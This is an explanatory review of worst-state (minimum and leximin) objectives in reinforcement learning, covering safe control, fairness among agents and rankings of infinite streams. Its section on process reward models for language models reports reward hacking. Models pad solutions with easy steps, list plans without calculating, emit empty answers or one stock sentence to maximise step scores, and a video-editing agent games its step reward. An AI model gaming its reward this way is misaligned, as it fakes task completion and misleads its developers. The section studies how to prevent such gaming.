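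A learned safety policy can make mistakes. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) study machines that must reach a target without failing on the way. They treat the learned policy's output as untrusted advice to a supervisory controller, so the guarantee does not depend on the network being right. They checked the method against exact and numerical solutions and in many simulated runs of two larger systems.

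### Swerving on a slippery road

A designer can also keep the task and safety in one learner and limit how much unsafe behaviour it may show. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a car to swerve around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. The car can fail by hitting the obstacle or by skidding out of control. Jiang and colleagues combine the margins for both with a smooth formula in which the worse one dominates. (They give safe states negative values, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.)

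They first estimated the safety value from recordings of five professional drivers, who made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. Adding mirrored and shifted copies of these runs brought the data to about 4.4 million samples. The learner used the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99. The region it marked as unsafe extended further in front of the obstacle at 15 metres per second than at 10, as expected from braking distances.

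A second learner then practised in simulation. Its reward favoured staying near the centre line, steering smoothly and reaching a point beyond the obstacle. The learner also incurred a cost of up to 1 per step whenever the learned safety value was negative, and the expected discounted sum of these costs had to stay below 1. Because this limit applies to a sum rather than to the minimum safety margin, a policy can spend ten steps at full cost in one run out of ten, and none in the others, and still stay within it. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the car remains in the safe set, which is itself an estimate.

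Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with two variants over ten random seeds. One variant based the cost on the current safety margin instead of the learned safety value. The other used a simpler rule to adjust the penalty for exceeding the cost limit.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the target | Lowest safety value | Average steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
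| Full method | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 0.093 |
| Present margin only | 100% | 70% | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| Simpler penalty rule | 100% | 90% | 0.017 | 0.115 |

No method hit the obstacle, so the benefit of looking ahead was in regaining control and returning to the lane. Ten seeds is a small sample for judging differences of this size. Comparing the methods by their lowest safety value is also biased, because two of the three used that same learned value in training.

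The researchers then drove the real car at about 15 metres per second on a slippery test site, with its electronic stability control turned off. They compared the learned policy with a controller that plans a collision-free path and follows it. With the learned policy, the car's peak rate of turning was 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1 for the other controller, and its peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24. The learned policy also steered more gently and kept a larger margin from the obstacle. But this was a single comparison, and both controllers avoided the obstacle.

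### One value for the task and for safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object both to pairing a task controller with a safety filter and to limiting expected cost. If the task controller ignores safety, the filter has to keep overriding it, and the machine jerks back and forth near the safety boundary. Limits on expected cost allow violations in individual runs. Rao and colleagues instead train one policy on a single value that covers both the task and safety.

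The learner uses Fisac and colleagues' recursion to estimate how safe its current policy is. It also estimates the total task reward that follows each action. Apart from a small term for the present step, an action's value is the lower of these two estimates. A robot that can pass an obstacle closely, go around it slowly or drive straight into it would score each option this way.

| Action | Task reward | Safety value | Lower of the two | Lower of the two, with margins multiplied by 100 |
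|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 80 | 3 | 3 | 80 |
| Go around slowly | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Drive into it | 100 | −1 | −1 | −100 |

With the original margins, the robot's choice depends only on safety, and it goes around slowly. With the larger margins, the cap no longer affects safe actions, so the choice between them depends on the task reward, and the unsafe action still ranks last.

The factor must be larger when safe policies come closer to the boundary. If the task reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, Rao and colleagues' formula gives 101 divided by the smallest safety value that any safe policy reaches. A smallest value of 0.1 therefore requires a factor of about 1,000. If the smallest value is 0, no finite factor is certain to be enough, though under a further condition the lost task reward shrinks towards 0 as the factor grows.

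Rao and colleagues prove that, with a large enough factor, learning converges to the highest task reward that any safe policy can achieve, and that the learned policy stays in the viability kernel whatever the disturbances. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. They assume that learning at some point comes close to values whose policy is safe, and that the discounted safety value is clearly negative for every action that could lead out of the kernel under some disturbance. Discounting can violate this second condition, because it can make an unavoidable failure look safe when it is a few steps away.

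For larger problems, Rao and colleagues use neural networks, to which the proof doesn't apply. They tested this version, JointSAC, on eleven simulated tasks in which robots have to walk, run or balance while an opponent disturbs them. The baselines were a safety filter and three learners that limit expected cost: PCPO, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag. Each method had 1,500 test runs per task, spread over five training seeds. Four of the tasks show how the results varied, with average reward first and average safety cost in brackets:

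| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,374 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 850 (0.01) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant with speed limit | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | −1,510 (0.04) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 453 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |

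JointSAC earned the highest reward on six of the eleven tasks. On four of the other five, the methods that earned more also had higher safety costs. The exception was a balancing task, which the filter and SAC-Lag solved perfectly and JointSAC almost perfectly.

The comparison with the filter is the most informative, because both methods are designed to prevent every violation. Each had an average cost of 0.00 on seven tasks, but the filter's highest average was 0.35 and JointSAC's was 0.03. JointSAC also earned more reward on ten tasks, often about twice as much. Letting the task reward shape the policy during training seems to work better than correcting a finished policy. Still, even one violation ruins a run under a minimum objective, and an average cost of 0.03 adds up to about 45 over 1,500 runs.

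Rao and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, designers must find the factor by trial and error, because a very large one can make the calculations unstable. Their method also requires a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the current state. Both are hard to obtain outside a laboratory or a simulator.

### The worst-off agent in place of the worst moment

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) similarly combines task reward with a minimum, but takes the minimum over individuals. In its simulations, four agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can survive on its health and the berries it carries. In one scenario, each agent has its own garden plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

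The agents, called RAWL·E agents after John Rawls, receive ordinary rewards for gathering, eating, sharing and surviving. An agent gains another 0.4 whenever its action raises the well-being of the worst-off agent. In the basic algorithm, the agent loses 0.4 whenever that well-being falls, but in the simulations it loses 0.4 when it could have raised that well-being and did something else. The comparison agents don't get this adjustment but receive slightly more for gathering and eating, so that the RAWL·E agents don't do better just because they collect more reward.

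This bonus only approximates maximin, because it ignores the size of each change. Under the basic algorithm, an agent that raised the lowest well-being in ten small steps and then reversed them all in one would gain 3.6. The method of Nägele and colleagues avoids this problem for minimums over time, because it rewards the agent by the exact amount the minimum changes.

Over 2,000 runs of the garden scenario, the RAWL·E societies did better on most measures:

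| Measure | Comparison agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Length of run (at most 50 steps) | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The difference in the fewest berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was tiny. The agents also developed more habits of sharing, such as throwing a berry when they were healthy, had berries to spare and had a neighbour who was doing badly.

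Total well-being rose along with the minimum, so in this small world helping the worst-off agent did not make the group as a whole worse off. But the comparison agents received no reward for anyone else's well-being, apart from a fixed bonus for throwing a berry. The experiment therefore shows that agents with a reason to help the worst-off do better than agents with little reason to help anyone. Testing whether the minimum itself matters would require comparing RAWL·E agents with agents that receive the same bonus for raising the group's *total* well-being.

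## What happened when language models were trained on their worst reasoning step?

A single wrong step can make a chain of reasoning fail, so the minimum objective seems a natural fit. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it writes out its working in steps. Developers can train it by rewarding correct final answers, but this doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong. A *process reward model* is a second model that scores each step, usually by how likely the step is to be correct.

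Developers often use these scores to choose between finished solutions, keeping the one whose lowest step score is highest. Standard training algorithms instead add the scores up, so many easy steps can outweigh a wrong one. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this summing is the main cause of *reward hacking* (earning a high reward without doing the task) in models trained on step scores. Their method, PURE, trains the model on the lowest score.

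### A four-step solution scored both ways

Suppose scores run from −1 for a clearly wrong step to 1 for a clearly correct one, and the third of four steps contains a mistake. The training algorithm gives each step a credit that determines how much the model's chance of writing that step again rises or falls.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
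| Credit under the sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Credit under PURE | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores, so even the wrong step gets positive credit. The flawed solution totals 1.8, slightly less than the 2.0 for a correct solution with four steps at 0.5. But if the model adds a sentence that restates the problem and scores 0.9, the flawed solution rises to 2.7 and overtakes the correct one. Under PURE, the flawed solution stays at −0.5 however many such sentences the model adds.

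If the worst of n steps is step w, PURE's credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w.

The steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it. The steps after it get nothing because they can't change the solution's value. To produce these credits with software that adds scores, Cheng and colleagues first replace each score rᵢ by

rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)),

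where T is a positive constant. The new scores add up to a soft minimum of the old ones, which approaches the true minimum as T approaches 0. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the four scores become almost exactly 0, 0, −0.5 and 0. With T = 1, they become 0.12, 0.12, −0.27 and 0.11. These add up to 0.08, so the good steps outweigh the mistake again.

When all scores are positive, PURE can give a worse step more credit than a better one. After a first step that scores 0.6, a second step that scores 0.3 gets a credit of 0.3, while one that scores 0.9 gets 0 because the worst step came earlier. Crediting each step with the change in the running minimum would instead give −0.3 and 0, so the better step would get more credit.

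### Accuracy and collapse

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on PRM800K, a collection of solutions whose steps people had marked as right or wrong. They then trained three models from the openly available Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round. The reward came from step scores alone, from checks of the final answer alone, or from step scores plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

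| Model | Before training | Step scores | Answer checks | Step scores and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Three models that other groups trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged between 47.0 and 48.9. Training on the lowest step score therefore worked about as well as checking every answer. It reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in about 30 per cent as many training steps, although people first had to label the scorer's training data.

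The advantage of combining the two rewards is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 per cent with both rewards and 60.0 with either alone. Without that test, the averages are 46.0 for both rewards, 45.4 for step scores and 45.3 for answer checks. The published figures also come from the best saved version of each model, which favours runs that happened to score well at one point by chance.

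Using the minimum instead of the sum made a much larger difference. When the scores for each reasoning step were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 training steps, whether or not the reward included answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30 per cent, below the untrained model's 39.5. The model had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. In one example, it listed seven stages for simplifying a trigonometric expression and never calculated anything. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

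This supports the claim that a minimum blocks compensation between steps, but the sum also grows with the number of steps, so the two differ in size. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) controls for size in a different task, where a language model manages its memory and a scorer rates each operation. Even when rescaled to the minimum's average size, the sum led to worse results. But training with the sum didn't show the pattern expected from reward hacking, where the model's scores rise while its performance falls. The minimum may therefore help for reasons other than preventing compensation.

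Models can exploit averages as well as sums. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many trivial steps when part of their reward was the average step score. The problem also affects agents that use tools. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's step reward kept rising after the 30th update while its task reward fell. Its designers suggest that it used up its limited turns on rewarded habits such as inspecting and reflecting. Phasing out the step reward between updates 20 and 30 reduced the reward hacking.

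### Other ways to block compensation

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already proposed an alternative to the minimum: subtracting a threshold from each step score and capping the result at 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the four scores in the example become 0, 0, −1 and 0, so extra easy steps add no reward. Unlike the minimum, this rule penalizes two mistakes more than one.

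Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, estimate the probability that each step is right if all earlier steps were, and reward the model with the logarithm of that probability. The rewards are never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the total. The sum of the rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is right. A solution of two steps, each with probability 0.5, therefore has a 0.25 probability of being right. Scoring it by its worst step would give 0.5 and ignore the other doubtful step. Zhang and colleagues report that training with these rewards was more resistant to reward hacking than training with other scorers, and about as accurate as training with answer checks.

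*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) criticises PURE for discarding the information in the higher scores. Ding, Lv and colleagues reran PURE on two of the same models and compared it with a method that adds the average step score to the answer reward. On 500 problems from the MATH collection, PURE scored 64.2 per cent with the smaller model and 71.4 with the larger, while the averaging method scored 64.0 and 71.0, differences of one and two problems.

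PURE did better when the larger model had many attempts at each problem. Averaged over budgets of 8 to 128 attempts, it solved 57 per cent of the AIME 2024 competition problems at least once, against 38 per cent for training on the average step score, though that test has only 30 problems. Ding and colleagues' method, which keeps all the step scores, reached 64.4 and 72.0 per cent on the MATH problems, so the information PURE discards seems to have mattered little there.

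### A second test of the same code

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code with two new scorers, usually with three random seeds per setting. One scorer was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and the other on the same solutions without those labels, using a language model's estimates of where the first mistake was.

With the first scorer, all three Qwen models ended up giving empty or very short answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after several hundred. The scorer gave a blank answer about 0.65. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, and the 1.5B model collapsed earlier with the checks than without them. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found training stable with the same share of checks. Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the original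 learning rate when they trained on step scores alone, which may have hastened those collapses. But both groups used the same learning rate with mixed rewards, so it can't explain the failures there.

With the second scorer, both Math models finished training with no signs of hacking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9, 37.9 and 42.1 per cent on three tests, compared with 80.1, 35.9 and 41.8 after training on answer checks. The training method was the same with both scorers, so its success depends heavily on the scorer.

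A minimum is also sensitive to random errors in the scores. *VeriGate* (2026) objects that one biased step score can distort the reward for a whole solution, and goes back to summing later scores to smooth out such errors. Longer solutions are more likely to be affected. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct five-step solution has a 10 per cent chance of having at least one step rejected, compared with 45 per cent for a correct thirty-step solution. Under a minimum, these errors favour writing fewer steps even when every step would be right.

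### Short and empty answers

Ending an answer early never lowers its minimum step score, so the theory predicts a preference for short answers, which several experiments found. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on step scores alone, the models eventually wrote nothing or replied with irrelevant phrases such as "Happy Birthday." The larger Math model reached this point at training step 270. The scorer rates each step from the text before it, so the score doesn't reflect that no solution will follow.

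In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems, with the lowest step score as its only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to 0. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no mistake, its lowest step score was high.

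A better scorer can change the form of this behaviour without removing it. With Gadetsky and colleagues' label-free scorer, Qwen2.5-7B began to hack at around the 100th training step, later than with the other scorer. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped, and received scores of up to 0.99. When they trained a third scorer on labels produced by the label-free one, the same model wrote its whole solution as a single long step. Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions written as a single step, but they traced the problem to a comparison between solutions that penalised those with more steps, and solved it by changing the comparison.

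Ding and colleagues trained a model on step scores alone, without taking a minimum, and its answers still shrank to meaningless strings. They suggest that low scores on early steps make the model less likely to continue. Taking the minimum does not reward a model for finishing, but stopping early helps only if the scorer rates an unfinished answer highly. The designer can remove that advantage by giving every unfinished answer the lowest possible score.

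Answer checks do this for the problems they cover, but they can accept long, repetitive solutions as correct. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, the model began to produce such solutions, and training collapsed four steps later, at step 365. Giving these solutions no reward barely helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

Rewarding a model for how far it gets before its first mistake would give it a reason to attempt more, but it could also encourage padding. *Cliff* (2026) works out when the reward encourages padding. Its main experiments set the extra credit for a correct opening to zero, so that a model can't earn more for a wrong solution by making the opening longer.

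### Carelessness after a mistake

The minimum objective should also make a model indifferent after a loss, so it might stop trying to recover once its solution contains a bad step. Noticing and correcting a mistake would not improve its result, because the mistake stays in the text and keeps its low score. This could be a serious drawback, since Cheng and colleagues note that backtracking and checking can improve reasoning.

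Neither their experiments nor those of Gadetsky and colleagues show whether this happened. Both groups track accuracy, rewards and answer length, but they don't measure the steps after a mistake separately from the steps before it. A direct test would give models trained with the sum, the average or the minimum the same half-finished solutions, each containing an error, and count how often each model corrects it. Answer checks might hide the effect, because they give the model a separate reason to recover.

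None of these experiments tests how an agent behaves over an unending future. Every solution ends after at most a few thousand words, so they provide no evidence about the long-run minimum or about risks that never stop accumulating. They also used small models from 2024, with no more than about 7 billion parameters.

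## How can the objective be made to care about more than the worst state?

The mildest repair, *leximin*, keeps every strict preference of the minimum objective and uses the other scores only to break ties. The economist Amartya Sen suggested it in 1970. For streams that end, the agent sorts each stream's scores from lowest to highest and prefers the stream with the higher score at the first place where the sorted lists differ. The streams (5, 9, 6) and (5, 5, 9) both have a minimum of 5, but they sort into (5, 6, 9) and (5, 5, 9), so the first ranks higher.

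Over a finite period, leximin satisfies strong Pareto and treats all moments equally. It still gives bad moments extreme priority. For example, it ranks 5, 5.01, 5.01 above 5, 5, 1000 because the worst values tie and the second-worst value is slightly higher in the first sequence.

### Sorting a stream that never ends

An endless stream can't always be sorted from worst to best. In 1, 0, 0, 0, …, the 1 would have to come after infinitely many 0s, so it would have no position in the list.

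*Ordering Infinite Utility Streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2005) applies leximin only to an opening part of each stream. Stream x ranks at least as high as y if, for some n, leximin ranks the first n scores of x at least as high as those of y, and x never scores below y after that. This puts both 5, 9, 5, 5, … and 5, 9, 5, 9, … above 5 forever. But it can't compare 4 forever with 1, 9, 1, 9, …, because neither stream stays at or above the other from any step on. The minimum objective ranks 4 forever higher, so this repair loses some of the preferences it was meant to keep.

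In 2004, Asheim and Bertil Tungodden added a continuity condition that allows more comparisons. Under rules of this type, x ranks above y if leximin ranks every sufficiently long opening part of x above the matching part of y. The stream of 4s then wins, because each opening part of the other stream contains a 1. Some pairs remain unranked, such as these two:

- 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …
- 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

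The first stream leads after one step, the second after three, the first again after five, and so on forever.

Bossert and colleagues proved that the complete rankings satisfying strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond equity are exactly those that extend their incomplete ranking. Such complete rankings exist, but Lauwers and William Zame showed that nobody can describe one explicitly, so a programmer can't build an agent that uses one.

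### A complete version

Asheim and Zuber (2011), in *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams*, get a complete ranking by ignoring some improvements instead. When scores can take only finitely many values, their method finds the lowest score that recurs forever in each future, reduces every higher score to that level, then sorts the results and compares them.

| Streams | Minimum | Complete leximin |
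|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 9, 9, … and 5 forever | Tie | First is better |
| 2, 9, 9, 9, … and 2, 2, 9, 9, … | Tie | First is better |
| 5, 9, 5, 9, … and 5 forever | Tie | Tie |
| 9, 5, 5, 5, … and 5 forever | Tie | Tie |

An agent with this objective no longer becomes apathetic after a loss. If its score has fallen to 4 once and it can now have either 10 or 4 forever, it chooses 10. It also no longer procrastinates in the two-state world where it can wait at 0 or move permanently to 1, because each wait adds another 0 to the sorted list.

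The drawback is that the agent becomes severely averse to one more bad step. In the world where waiting scores 0.5 and stopping later always scores higher, this agent stops after one wait and scores two thirds forever. Waiting 97 more times would give it 0.99 forever, but would also add 97 steps at 0.5. Likewise, a poor planner still refuses to save, because saving lowers its worst score.

Asheim and Zuber argue that ignoring scores above the lowest recurring one may be reasonable for a rule with such extreme priorities, because infinitely many other moments are worse. Any rule that treats all rearrangements alike must ignore even some improvements that reach every moment. They give these two streams:

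- 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …
- 1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …

The first is higher at every step, yet both contain the same scores.

The two ways of extending leximin can also rank the same two streams in opposite orders. The complete version ranks 0, 1, 1, 1, … above 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, whose scores approach 0. The versions that compare opening parts rank the second stream higher, because its scores are all positive, while every opening part of the first stream contains a 0.

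### Why a single number cannot do the job

An agent that takes expected values must assign a number to each stream. Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that no such assignment can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even when the streams contain only 0s and 1s.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as f₁, f₂, f₃, …. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let the stream x(p) have a 1 at step n if fₙ is less than p, and a 0 otherwise.
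2. Let x⁺(p) be the same stream with one 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, x⁺(p) has a higher value than x(p), which leaves a gap between them on the number line.
3. Take a larger number q. The stream x(q) has a 1 wherever x(p) does, and at infinitely many other steps. Swapping two steps of x⁺(p), if necessary, moves its extra 1 to one of those steps. By finite anonymity, this doesn't change its value. Since x(q) is now better at some steps and worse at none, its value is higher than that of x⁺(p).
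4. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p, so every real number has its own separate gap. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are too few fractions to give every real number a different one.

Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004), in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, don't consider the lack of a number a serious shortcoming. They note that, for some of their rankings, it matters only when two streams differ at infinitely many steps. That is less reassuring for a planner, because any choice with permanent effects produces streams that differ in this way.

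The problem disappears over a fixed number of steps T if there are finitely many scores, because an ordinary sum of penalties can then reproduce leximin. The penalty is 0 for the best score, 1 for the next, T + 1 for the one below, (T + 1)² below that, and so on, so a single step at a low score is penalized more than T steps at the score above it. But with 1,000 steps and ten scores, the largest penalty is about 10²⁴ times the smallest nonzero one, too wide a range for ordinary learning software to handle accurately. No finite penalty is large enough over unending time.

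Asheim and Zuber describe a numerical formula that treats all times equally and approaches their complete leximin. It discounts scores by their rank instead of their date. Leaving out an optional rescaling of the scores, the value is

ℓ + (1 − δ) × [(x₁ − ℓ) + δ(x₂ − ℓ) + δ²(x₃ − ℓ) + …],

where ℓ is the long-run minimum, x₁, x₂, x₃, … are the scores below ℓ in rising order, and δ is between 0 and 1. A stream with k steps at 2 and the rest at 9 is worth 2 + 7δᵏ, whenever the 2s occur.

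| Steps at 2 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 5.50 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 3.75 | 7.67 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 4.44 |

The formula gives nearly the minimum when δ is small and nearly the long-run minimum when δ is near 1, so it is a usable compromise between the two worst-state objectives. A disaster counts the same however far away it is, but the formula still ignores everything above the lowest recurring score. If every policy carries a constant risk of falling to the worst state, that state recurs or becomes permanent under all of them, so they all have the same value again.

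### Fair shares over endless time

*Long-term Fairness with Bounded Worst-case Losses* (Balan, Richards and Luke, 2008) applies leximin to people instead of moments, which avoids sorting an endless stream. Each person's utility is their average reward so far, and these utilities can always be sorted because the number of people is finite.

In one example, a department assigns two professors to an easy class and a hard one each term. The professor with the easy class receives 10 and the other receives 0, while teaching both classes together gives each professor 1. If the classes continue forever, alternating who teaches the easy class is best and gives each professor an average of 5. In general, a planner can find the best share of time for each action by solving a series of linear programs, whose number grows at most with the square of the number of actions. The best shares may be irrational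 numbers. If the easy class is worth 1 to one professor and √2 to the other, no repeating schedule reaches the optimum exactly, but a schedule that never repeats can approach it in the limit.

The problem is harder when nobody knows when the classes will end. Balan and colleagues measure how far each professor's total falls short of what the long-run optimum would have given them by the time classes end. Alternating leaves one professor 5 short after every odd term, and giving each professor two easy terms in a row leaves one of them 10 short. Finding the schedule with the smallest worst shortfall is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof shows that a fast method for finding this schedule could also tell whether a collection of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem.

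Minimizing the next shortfall is a poor substitute. A planner that does this always has the professors teach together, which leaves each of them only 4 short after one term but 400 short after a hundred. Balan and colleagues' planner instead chooses the action it has used least relative to that action's ideal share. A variant chooses the action that would be least ahead of its share after one more use. Both methods are fast and keep every shortfall below a fixed limit, so the averages approach the optimum.

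If the same professor always gets the easy class first, the two professors' worst shortfalls are 0 and 5. If they take turns getting it first, both are 5. Leximin prefers the first schedule, although the second seems fairer.

This approach counts every moment of each person's life, but it lets good moments make up for terrible ones. The limit on shortfalls restores some protection by keeping each person's total from falling too far behind, but a single moment can still be very bad.

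### A soft minimum over time

One common formula for a soft minimum is

−(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βr)),

where r is the score and β sets the strength of the priority for low scores. For a stream that is half 5s and half 9s, the ordinary average is 7. The soft minimum is 6.80 at β = 0.1, 5.67 at β = 1 and 5.14 at β = 5. The stream now ranks above 5 forever, and raising some of its 9s would improve it further if the share of steps affected is above zero.

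When nothing is random, this objective ranks streams just as the ordinary average does after replacing each score r with −e^(−βr). A standard planner can therefore maximise it without keeping track of the running minimum. Its main weakness appears when a stream of 9s contains an occasional 0:

| How often the 0 occurs | Average | Soft minimum (β = 1) | Long-run minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
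| Every 10 steps | 8.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 8.99 | 6.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Every million steps | 9.00 | 8.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Once | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The soft minimum gives an agent a reason to make recurring disasters rarer, which neither worst-state objective does. But any finite number of disasters takes up a zero fraction of an unending future, so the soft minimum gives them no weight at any β.

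Giving earlier steps more weight solves this problem, because every improvement at a single step then counts. But it also makes the agent impatient, so a sufficiently distant disaster barely lowers the total value. With discounted weights, γ = 0.99 and β = 1, a stream of 9s with one 0 is worth 4.59 if the 0 comes first, 5.58 if it comes after 100 steps and almost 9 if it comes after 1,000.

A soft minimum also needs scores whose sizes mean something, so the ordinal argument for the minimum doesn't support it.

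### A required level with a sum above it

When engineers add task rewards to a machine that must stay safe, they often set a minimum level and maximise a sum or an average among the plans that meet it. For example, four plans might produce these streams: 5 forever; 2 once and then 9 forever; 9 for 100 steps and then 3 forever; and 5 and 9 alternating forever. If the required level is 4, only the first and last qualify, and an agent that maximises the long-run average chooses the last. If the level is 3, the third also qualifies, and an agent that maximises the discounted average with γ = 0.9 chooses it, even though it stays at 3 forever after the first 100 steps.

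A required level can also lead a poor planner to save. A planner with a stock of 100 that must consume at least 9 a year can consume 9 in the first year and 10.1 every year after that, which the minimum objective rules out. But the sum also gives the planner the usual reasons to gather resources and stay switched on.

In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas describe a thresholded leximin that also works when no plan meets the requirement. The agent first maximises the lower of the achieved level and the required level, which gets it as close to the requirement as possible, and then maximises its other objectives. Smith and colleagues object that designers may not know the right level, and that a sudden drop from high priority to none once that level is reached may not match what people value.

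A required level gives no protection if every policy faces a constant risk of disaster, because all policies then tie on the first criterion and the sum decides between them. A discounted sum still favours the policy with the lower risk.

### A discounted sum plus a long-run term

Chichilnisky's mixture has two parts. In the version that Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky give, the value of a stream r₁, r₂, r₃, … is

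λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + … + φ(r),

where the weights λ are positive with a finite sum, and φ(r) is the limit of the scores when they settle down. The first part makes every single improvement count, and the second keeps the distant future from losing all its weight. For streams that never settle, the definition of φ relies on a theorem that proves a suitable extension exists without giving a formula for it.

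A designer could use the long-run minimum as the second part instead. With equal weight on that and the discounted average at γ = 0.9, the four streams above are worth 5, 8.65, 6.00 and 5.95, so no two tie. But mixtures of this kind can leave an agent with no best plan, as in the standard growth model. This mixture also gives almost no weight to a single distant disaster.

Using the minimum as the second part avoids that last problem. Suppose the minimum has weight w, and a plan raises the discounted average from 5 to 9 but leads to a single 0 in the distant future, which lowers the minimum from 5 to 0. The agent gains 4(1 − w) and loses 5w, so it rejects the plan if w is above 4/9. Every improvement still counts, and a disaster lowers the second term by the same amount whenever it comes. However, the designer has to choose w, and the agent still discounts the improvements. Nägele and colleagues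 used a similar objective for a simulated lunar lander.

Chichilnisky's long-run term can also ignore whole groups, such as all generations that live after a meteorite strike. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky show how to avoid this if the groups correspond to ways history could develop. They arrange events in a tree, with a branch for each possible development, and divide the long-run weight among the branches so that the consequences of every event on a branch that can continue forever get a positive share. The method works because it doesn't try to protect every conceivable group, such as everyone born in a prime-numbered year.

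### Soft maximin across objectives

Smith and colleagues apply a soft minimum to an agent's objectives instead of to moments in time. Their agents have a *performance* objective, which rewards finishing a task, and an *alignment* objective, which penalises harmful side effects. For each action, an agent estimates the future total under each objective, transforms both estimates and adds them up. The most successful transformation, *split-function exp-log loss aversion* (SFELLA), is

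- ln(x + 1) if x is positive
- 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 10 on one objective is worth 2.40, while a loss of 1 on the other is worth −1.72 and a loss of 3 is worth −19.09. The agent would accept the smaller loss in exchange for the gain, but not the larger one. A strict maximin agent would reject both trades and do nothing. Smith and colleagues warn that this could paralyse an agent with dozens of objectives, because nearly every action makes something worse.

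The method was tested in four small grid worlds from earlier research. In two of them, an agent delivers bottles that it may drop on the way. It can pick up dropped bottles in one world, but in the other they break. In the third world, the agent has to push a box out of the way without getting it stuck in a corner. In the fourth, it can take a long way round or go through doors that it should close behind it.

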